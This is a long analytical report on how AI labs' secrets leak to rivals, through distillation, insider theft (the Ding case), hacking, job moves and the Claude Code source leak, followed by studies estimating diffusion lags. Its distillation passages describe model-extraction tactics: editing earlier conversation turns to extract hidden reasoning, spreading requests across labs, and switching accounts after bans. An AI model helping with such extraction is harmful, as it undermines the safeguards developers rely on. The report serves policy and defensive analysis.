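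Some details of the advisory are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which could explain some of the later entries on the list, but not GPT-5, which came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot's campaign targeted Anthropic's Opus models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had already reported researchers' complaints in July that the claims about K3 lacked evidence.

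Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the improvement was "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify it precisely either. Anthropic also has a stake in how large the gain is thought to be, since it supports limits on chip exports and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress under those limits look more independent than it is. On the public evidence, Toner's judgement is the safer one.

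### Countermeasures and their effect

Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. It has built classifiers to detect extraction, asks suspicious accounts to prove their identity, and has restricted editing of earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract hidden reasoning. The security agencies go beyond these measures and recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers. Each measure risks affecting honest customers, as Toner points out, because a request for a well-reasoned answer looks the same whoever sends it.

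Companies can detect more copying when they share information, since one copier may spread its requests over several labs' models. They can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Toner told the senators that companies already share some information on distillation under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of antitrust liability. She asked the Justice Department to clarify that companies may cooperate on defence.

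The American government has mostly issued warnings and studied the problem. In April the White House promised to share information, help develop good defensive practice and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Senators introduced a bill against model theft the same month, partly because it is unclear whether existing law on hacking, copyright or economic espionage covers distillation, as Lohn testified. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese model company over distillation.

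In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that any of this will achieve much. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists also want American models, and a grey market of account sellers and resellers sells them access for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers keep their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers, so transcripts would still be for sale even if no Chinese lab ever opened an account.

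Blocking seems to work in places, though it often moves the copying elsewhere. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba switched to a second set. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and the best model from another American lab. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta models in November, after OpenAI and Anthropic made access harder (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

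The best evidence of a real slowdown is also from November, when Zhipu missed the planned release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A single unnamed source familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another possible cause is a US rule that began on 19 November to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, though officials issued guidance on 1 December that gives some operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Even if distillation was the core of Zhipu's work, losing some of it has not stopped the company. On 23 November it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models about three or four times its size because of a new design.

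Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the anti-distillation measures to slow updates to existing models, because those updates depend on post-training. He expects the chip rule to slow the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

### What secrecy still protects

For some advances, guarding the algorithm is nearly pointless while the model itself is for sale. If a secret post-training recipe makes a model better at writing code, a rival can collect the better code and train on it without learning the recipe. Klein told Fox News that distillation extracts what reinforcement learning adds to a model, and reinforcement learning is the stage where Chan expects the countermeasures to have the most effect.

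Pretraining advances are much better protected than post-training ones. A method that trains the same model with less compute leaves no trace in the model's answers, and the copier still has to pay for its own base model. Nobody outside the labs knows how their gains divide between pretraining and post-training, but suppose a lab's secrets raise its effective compute sixfold, threefold through pretraining and twofold through post-training. Even if a copier got the full benefit of the post-training advances, the leaked share would be ln 2 / ln 6, or about 39%, and the lab would keep a threefold lead.

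A copier also gets the result of a method without being able to repeat it. The lab can apply its method to the next model at once, while the copier has to wait for that model to go on sale and then collect new answers. But access to a strong model can also narrow this gap by helping the copier do its own research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments and advance its research on model architecture. That help could lead Alibaba to make the same advances itself, and protecting the original secrets would not prevent that.

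A lab can avoid distillation by not selling the model. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. But withholding a model has a drawback. Lohn told the commission when Mythos was new that if China wanted to know what the model could do, it would have to steal it.

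## Theft, job moves and accidents: the Google conviction and the Claude Code source leak

A rival can learn through distillation only what a product shows its customers. To learn the rest, it needs a lab's files, its code or people who have worked there. In the best-documented theft of files, a software engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential documents from Google. His case went to a full trial, so the public record covers what he took, how Google found out and what he did with the material.

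### What Linwei Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

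Reports differ on how much the former Google engineer took because they count different things. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed that 105 of those documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably refers to this smaller set.

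The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Two cover the design of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and the machines built around them. One covers the software that makes thousands of TPUs work together. Two cover the machines and software for GPUs, the AI chips that Google buys from another company. The last two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines. No category covers a model's architecture, training recipe or training data.

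The files therefore held mainly infrastructure designs. Better infrastructure lets a developer get more useful work out of the chips it owns, so the files would mostly have added to a rival's physical compute and done little for its algorithmic efficiency. A rival could still have gained a lot from them. The GPU software documents dealt with keeping hundreds of chips in step, a skill Cottier ranked second among the obstacles to copying GPT-3. The TPU designs would have been harder to use, since a rival would have had to get similar chips manufactured.

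Ding planned to use the files he uploaded. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing clusters of AI chips. The company wrote in a document about Google's platform of ten thousand chips that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

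Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding skip large parts of the design process. The defence replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The judge sided with the defence on use, finding that Ding had never built a product from the documents and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going, according to the defence filing described in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Ding's lawyers say the start-up, Zhisuan, is now defunct. Based on the public record, rivals gained almost nothing from the 14,000 stolen pages.

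### How Google found out

Google had more protection than many companies. It logged file transfers, required two-factor authentication and limited network access for employees travelling to China. It also had an automatic alert for when an employee logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Yet for a year Ding uploaded files from Google's network without anyone stopping him.

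He attracted attention on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

Three days later Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company only then searched his network history and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023, 19 months after the first one. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when he was abroad. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

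Google's logs already contained the evidence, and Ding gave Google a reason to check them by uploading files from China and pitching his own company in public. If he had stopped in May 2023 and kept quiet, he might still have the files.

### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for each category of trade secret. Trade secret theft requires that the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner and knows that the owner will be harmed. Economic espionage requires that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one.

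Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts in June. In August he overturned the espionage verdicts because Ding had uploaded the files by spring 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding that by then Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge saw no sign that Ding meant to hand over secrets to anyone in that government.

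On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge called the theft "systematic, brazen" and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution. The size of the fine is unclear because Mint gives $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500.

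The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

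### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

Outsiders can also steal information. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check what the hacker read, but the timing suggests it could have been valuable. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, architecture or training method, and staff were probably discussing these details in the months before. A forum also holds things that formal design documents often leave out, such as doubts and failed experiments. So this small intrusion may have exposed more algorithmic secrets than Ding's 14,000 pages.

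OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board afterwards that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him and said the memo was not the reason. The public learned of the breach about 15 months after the staff did, and only because people familiar with it spoke to a reporter.

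### What an employee may take to a new job

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. American law protects information as a trade secret only if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The defence said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. The jury rejected the argument, but sharing secrets widely inside a company can weaken its claim to legal protection.

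Trade secret law allows a rival to work out a secret by taking apart a product it has bought or by discovering the same thing independently. Employees may take their general skill and experience to a competitor, even if they acquired them at their old employer's expense. They may not take a specific secret, even if they remember it instead of copying it. But the company has to prove what a former employee disclosed, which is much harder when nothing was copied.

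The line between skill and secret is also hard to draw in AI research. Suppose a researcher learns at one lab that a certain way of rewarding a model fails at scale. After moving to another lab, the researcher tells a colleague who proposes the same approach that it probably won't work. That advice could be expert judgement, a trade secret or both. DeepSeek spent compute on step-by-step grading and branching search before giving them up, and a brief warning from a former OpenAI employee might have spared it that work.

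Many American employers in other industries reduce this risk with non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a set period. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses with employees since 1872. Its courts also don't let an employer block a move on the grounds that the new job would inevitably lead the employee to disclose secrets. A 2016 federal law forbids judges to stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

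Britain allows reasonable non-compete clauses. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to them for up to a year. Such a clause delays a leak without preventing it. By then the old employer has improved on the methods the researcher knows, but the new employer may still lack some of them.

Hiring a competitor's staff is legal, and the suits brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible for secrets they may have taken. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had recruited xAI's staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She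 found that the complaint accused several departing employees of misconduct but did not adequately allege that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal or had used what they took.

The evidence was stronger in a case involving the chip company Broadcom. Peter Kim, an engineer there, took files before he left and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Prosecutors would have had much less evidence if he had relied on his memory.

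### The Claude Code leak

The largest known release of a lab's working code was an accident. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic distributes the program in a compressed, hard-to-read form, but one version included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. Anyone who downloaded it could recover about half a million lines of code in nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the leak exposed no customer data or credentials.

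The leaked code was the harness, the software around the model that turns it into a working assistant. It contained Anthropic's instructions to the model, the rules for running commands and asking permission, and the methods for condensing long conversations that no longer fit in the model's working memory. It also contained switches for unreleased features. Readers found a setting that sends out descriptions of fake tools to spoil the data of anyone distilling the model. The leak did not include model weights, training data or the code that trains Claude.

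A harness can count as an algorithmic advance, since a better one lets the same model complete more tasks. The leak showed competitors the unreleased features before customers saw them. But rivals could already study good examples, because OpenAI and Google had published the source code of their own command-line programming assistants in 2025. Anthropic had also tuned its harness to Claude, so parts of it would probably help other models less.

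Programmers put copies of the code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, within hours. Anthropic sent takedown notices that removed thousands of repositories, including some that contained none of the leaked code, and then withdrew most of the notices. One developer published a rewrite in another programming language, which quickly became one of the most popular projects on the site. There is no public proof that a competing lab used the code to improve its product, although engineers at any lab could have read it. Copying the code would risk a copyright claim, but copyright does not cover the ideas in it.

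### What each route carries and why the count is too low

| Route | What it carries | What the recipient still needs | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files (Ding, OpenAI's forum) | Exact designs and written discussion, as they stood on the day of the theft | Engineers who can apply them, often similar hardware | Transfer logs, if someone checks them |
| Remembered knowledge (job moves) | Ideas, judgement and knowledge of what failed | Time to rebuild the code and repeat some tests | A record of the move, but rarely of what the person passed on |
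| Working code (Claude Code) | A method that runs at once, with its details settled | The model, data or chips that the code was written for | Public copies after an accident, or similarities in a rival's private code |

What employees remember when they change jobs is probably the most important of these routes for algorithmic secrets. Many advances are short enough to remember, and a lab with good engineers can write its own code once it knows what to build. Job moves are also legal and common, but they leave the least evidence, so they appear least often in lists of cases.

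Known cases therefore give a minimum number of leaks but not a rate. The public hears of a theft only if the company notices it and someone then discloses it. If companies notice half of all thefts and a fifth of those become public, each known case represents ten thefts. If they notice a tenth and a twentieth of those become public, each represents 200. Nobody knows either fraction. Google took 19 months to notice Ding's theft, and his carelessness helped it do so. OpenAI noticed its intrusion but kept it private. Known cases also cannot confirm or refute forecasters' guesses about how many lab employees secretly work for foreign governments.

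Even a complete list of leaks would not be enough to estimate how much of a lab's algorithmic progress reaches its rivals, because one conversation about a new training method could help a rival more than all of Ding's files. Researchers have to estimate it from results, by comparing how quickly different labs' models improve and how much of the improvement their rivals match.

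## Studies that estimate how much progress stays inside a lab

Researchers can estimate leakage from results by measuring how efficiently different developers turn compute into capability, or how long weaker models take to match stronger ones. They can also ask insiders how much they know before everyone else does. People who need a leakage rate often use one of these numbers, although the researchers were answering other questions.

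### Separating shared progress from a developer's own

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT made the most direct attempt to separate methods that the whole field uses from those of a single developer, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Then they fitted this equation:

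$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10}c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here yᵢ is model i's score after a correction for guessing, and the left side is the log-odds of that score (0 for 50%, about 1 for 73%). The model's training compute is cᵢ, δₜ is the same for every model released in the same period, νⱼ is the same for every model from the same developer, and εᵢ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

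The estimate of β_c was 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. An effect of size e is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/0.79). Models released from July 2024 to March 2025 scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models released before October 2023 with the same compute, which is equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues call this gain shared algorithmic progress.

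They call the developer effects "secret sauce" and measure them against a group of small developers. Their published coefficients imply these factors:

| Developer | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically distinguishable from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 times | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 times | Yes |
| xAI | 13 times | No |
| OpenAI | 10 times | No |
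| Anthropic | 9 times | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times | Yes |
| Google | 6 times | Yes |
| Meta | 5 times | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | No |

This ranking is a poor guide to who has the best secrets. The top three developers all publish the weights of many of their models. Nvidia made its very efficient Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into what remained, and it published the method. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Mertens and colleagues say that "secret sauce" includes good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill, so a developer can have a lot of it without keeping anything secret.

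The estimates for the labs with the most secrets to protect are very uncertain. OpenAI's effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so the data are consistent with anything from no advantage over small developers to an advantage of several hundred times. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rarely disclose their training compute, and for 16 models the researchers relied on guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use when they answer.

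Models from the same company also differed. After the adjustments for compute and release period, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A lab has access to all its own secrets, so most of this spread must have other causes, such as failed experiments or models built for special purposes. Some of it may come from methods that a lab discovered partway through the period, which a constant developer effect cannot capture.

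Differences between developers mattered little at the frontier. The best model in the early data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the late data was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. The extra compute accounts for 2.9 points of log-odds, shared progress for 0.7 and the difference between the two developers for 0.3. GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 points because it was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. The developer difference is equivalent to only about 2.4 times as much compute.

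Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Progress shared across the major developers and differences between them contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, but their data support a weaker claim, that some developers are consistently more efficient than others.

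The equation cannot show how much of a lab's progress leaks because it gives each developer one constant effect. Suppose a lab improves its algorithms threefold a year and every improvement reaches its rivals six months later. The lab is always about 1.7 times as efficient as its rivals, so the regression gives 1.7. It also gives 1.7 for a lab that publishes everything immediately except a single 1.7-fold improvement that never leaks, even though the two labs need very different security.

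Shared progress is also hard to interpret because it combines leaks, publications and independent discoveries. The period effect was 0.70 for models released between October 2023 and June 2024 and 0.69 for later ones, so the whole 7.5-fold gain appeared by June 2024. Progress probably did not stop then. More likely, the estimate also depends on which models developers released.

### Whether copying can offset a tenfold compute gap

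*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, considers how much a lab can gain by imitating a richer one. It reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A lab with a tenth of the compute could try to invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Any of these helps it catch up only if it gains more than the leaders do, because a method that both sides adopt leaves the tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

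Epoch doubts that poorer labs can invent more than richer ones. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so richer labs can test more ideas. Richer labs also pay better. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, the OpenAI and Anthropic salaries are about twice as high. Researchers who move from rich labs to poor ones take knowledge with them, but others move the other way, and rich labs read what poor labs publish.

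The best evidence on reproducing methods comes from biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a prediction contest in late 2020, and a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published in July 2021, on the same day as the team's paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The outline was enough for the team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the remaining gap came from the unpublished details and DeepMind's use of perhaps twice the compute.

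Epoch also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If this is true, secrecy protected OpenAI from its strongest competitor for almost no time after the announcement. Weaker labs may still have needed months to do the same work.

Epoch still thinks that such spillovers fall well short of closing a tenfold gap. Economists have estimated that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. As Epoch acknowledges, market value is quite different from compute efficiency, so this estimate is weak evidence either way. Training time is a stronger argument, because a lab that learned every detail of a rival's method on release day would still need about three months to train a new model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

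Epoch expects distillation to give poorer labs their largest gain, perhaps a several-fold reduction in compute. It bases this on a few loosely comparable cases. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, and the results depended heavily on the subject. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%.

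Epoch judges that none of this fully makes up for having a tenth of the compute. It gives no leakage rate, and it presents "several-fold" as a weak guess. Still, the estimate suggests that a rival can gain more from the leader's product than from its methods. A study that ignores distillation will wrongly attribute much of that gain to leaked algorithms.

### How long open models take to catch up

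The most widely quoted figure on diffusion is how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch study found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025.

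Epoch scores models on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch judged significance by resampling the test results many times, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This standard is lenient, and the lag would grow to six months if Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's.

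The score gap suggests a longer lag than the time gap does. Open models trailed by 8 ECI points on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which Epoch compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. The scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models that spring, scored 152, with an interval from 148 to 159 that includes the central scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

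Epoch gives two reasons why four months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, and closed labs do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) measures the first effect by recording, on 17 tests, how many months pass between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. The lag was 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. The lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

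Developers of open models may therefore be training for the public tests, deliberately or by failing to remove test questions from their data. Part of the difference could also come from how the private tests are run. Testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that the questions stay private, and a poorly configured host can make a model perform worse. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made some of the judgement calls about which results to compare, though people reviewed them.

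Lags also vary by subject and by which developers are compared. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reading furniture-assembly photographs. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* also puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and attributes it to a roughly tenfold advantage in compute, an explanation that doesn't depend on labs keeping secrets.

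Whether the gap between developers is growing depends on the scale used to measure it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any test with a maximum score, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially, because the leader runs out of room to improve. On scales without a maximum, such as the length of task that a model can complete, the gap can last forever. Their model assumes that all developers share the same algorithmic progress, so a narrowing gap on an exam doesn't show that secrets are leaking faster.

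### Why catching up costs so much less than leading

MIRI's catch-up estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year measures compute instead of time. MIRI set a threshold at every five points on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and fitted a separate trend in the compute required to reach each one. The rates ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. The figure of about 60-fold is an average weighted by MIRI's own judgement of how reliable each threshold was.

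MIRI's overall estimate, which also takes other research into account, is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Some of these rates have little to do with algorithms, as the most extreme case shows. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in the data to pass 45 points. A week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with about a tenth of the estimated compute. Algorithms had not improved tenfold in a week. xAI had used far more compute than it needed, which made the next developer look very efficient.

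Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that the result depended entirely on inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model. MIRI reran the analysis without them and got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overestimated catch-up progress, but agreed that the true rate was well above threefold.

Catch-up can also be fast within one company. MIRI checked its trend against two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of around 40-fold a year. Alibaba already knew how it had built the earlier model, so it did not need a leak from a competitor to train the later one with less compute, though it may have learned from competitors as well.

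MIRI gives several reasons why catching up may be faster than progress at the frontier, including leaked methods, distillation, and the knowledge that a goal is achievable. The ratio of the catch-up rate to the usual threefold rate would mostly reflect differences in how the two rates were estimated, rather than the amount of copying, because the estimates cover different years and stages of training.

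### What an insider knows

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares a job at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, with a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know about AI a few months from now. His median guess is that the crystal ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job. Lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer, but he did not run a formal survey and says he would like someone else to do one.

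Shlegeris based the figure on which information would help him make AI development go well, so it does not measure how long secrets last, although it has become popular for that purpose. He considered safety practices, knowledge of new models' abilities, and algorithms, and concluded that algorithms had historically mattered least. A competitor would rank them very differently. For example, Shlegeris dismisses the mix of training data as unimportant, but a rival engineer might want that most.

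He also starts with a lot of leaked information. He talks to lab researchers constantly, and some occasionally tell him things that seem to be important company secrets. The 2.5 months therefore measure only what a well-connected researcher in California hasn't already heard. An engineer at DeepSeek in Hangzhou probably hears less, so they would gain more from the same job.

The essay's examples are more informative than the number. OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the "Chinchilla" result, a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, when DeepMind published it in 2022. He thinks OpenAI also learned well before others that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains. A rival that knew this could have saved a great deal of compute, and the knowledge would have left no trace in any product.

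Shlegeris doubts that labs have many important algorithmic secrets, partly because open models are close behind despite having less compute and worse data. He concedes in a footnote that open models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their scores understate how far behind their algorithms are. One LessWrong commenter added that open developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and trail by more elsewhere. Another argued that reading a lab's results is less useful than running experiments there, which would limit what a leaked document could convey.

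### Converting delays into effective compute

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a lab whose algorithms are d months ahead has a 3^(d/12)-fold lead in effective compute. The table applies this formula to the delays above, using nine months for the private tests. The last column uses MIRI's median catch-up rate for comparison.

| Delay | Basis | Lead at threefold a year | Lead at 16-fold a year |
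|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | Shlegeris's guess about inside information | 1.26 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | Open models, Epoch AI's main estimate | 1.44 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | Open models, Epoch AI's stricter test | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 9 months | Open models on private tests | 2.3 times | 8 times |

For recent years the true rate probably lies between the two. Small leads in effective compute produce small differences in ability. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that under standard scaling laws a developer needs about 90 times as much compute to halve a model's error rate on a fixed task, so a developer with 1.44 times as much effective compute as a rival would make only about 5% fewer errors. An advance that adds a new ability, as o1's reasoning did, can matter far more than this calculation suggests.

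The table is based on the assumption that the delay is in algorithms. That assumption is doubtful for Shlegeris's figure, which also covers safety practices and unreleased models, and almost certainly wrong for open models.

### Why a lag does not reveal the leaked share

Open models trail the leading models by four to ten months, and a shortage of compute could explain that entire lag even if open developers knew all of the leader's algorithmic secrets. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the effective compute of leading models grows 15-fold a year. A rival with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute would then reach any given level about ten months after the leader.

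Distillation pulls the other way by shortening the lag. The following equation puts both effects together:

$$r = \frac{D \times 15^{L}}{R}$$

L is the lag in years, R is the leader's compute divided by the rival's, and D is the compute the rival saves through distillation. The result, r, is how many times as efficient as the rival's algorithms the leader's must be to produce the lag. R is set to 10, close to Epoch's estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5.

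| Lag | No saving from distillation | Fourfold saving | Tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 months | 0.76 | 3.0 | 7.6 |

A value below 1 means the rival has the better algorithms. With a four-month lag and no distillation, the rival's algorithms would have to be four times as efficient as the leader's, which is hard to believe. So either distillation helps a good deal or the lag is longer than four months. Every other combination in the table is at least conceivable, and Epoch's "several-fold" guess fits most of them.

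Suppose that the two labs had equal algorithms two years ago and that the leader has since improved its own ninefold. If r is 1, the rival has matched the whole gain. On a log scale, it has matched half the gain if r is 3 and only 8% if r is 7.6. These shares are upper limits on how much leaked by routes other than distillation, because they include whatever the rival discovered for itself. The Chinchilla result shows that separate labs can make the same discovery within a short time, so a rival that matched the full gain may have learned anywhere from none to all of it from the leader.

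Using release dates adds another error, which can run in either direction. Counting from the leader's release understates its head start. This happens with GPT-4 as well as o1, since OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Shlegeris. Followers also delay their releases, which can make the leader's head start look longer than it was. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than five months after OpenAI announced o1. If Anthropic really had the method working within two weeks, secrecy didn't cause most of that delay. But Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew how to train reasoning models. Both accounts are hearsay, and they suggest different delays before rivals learned the method.

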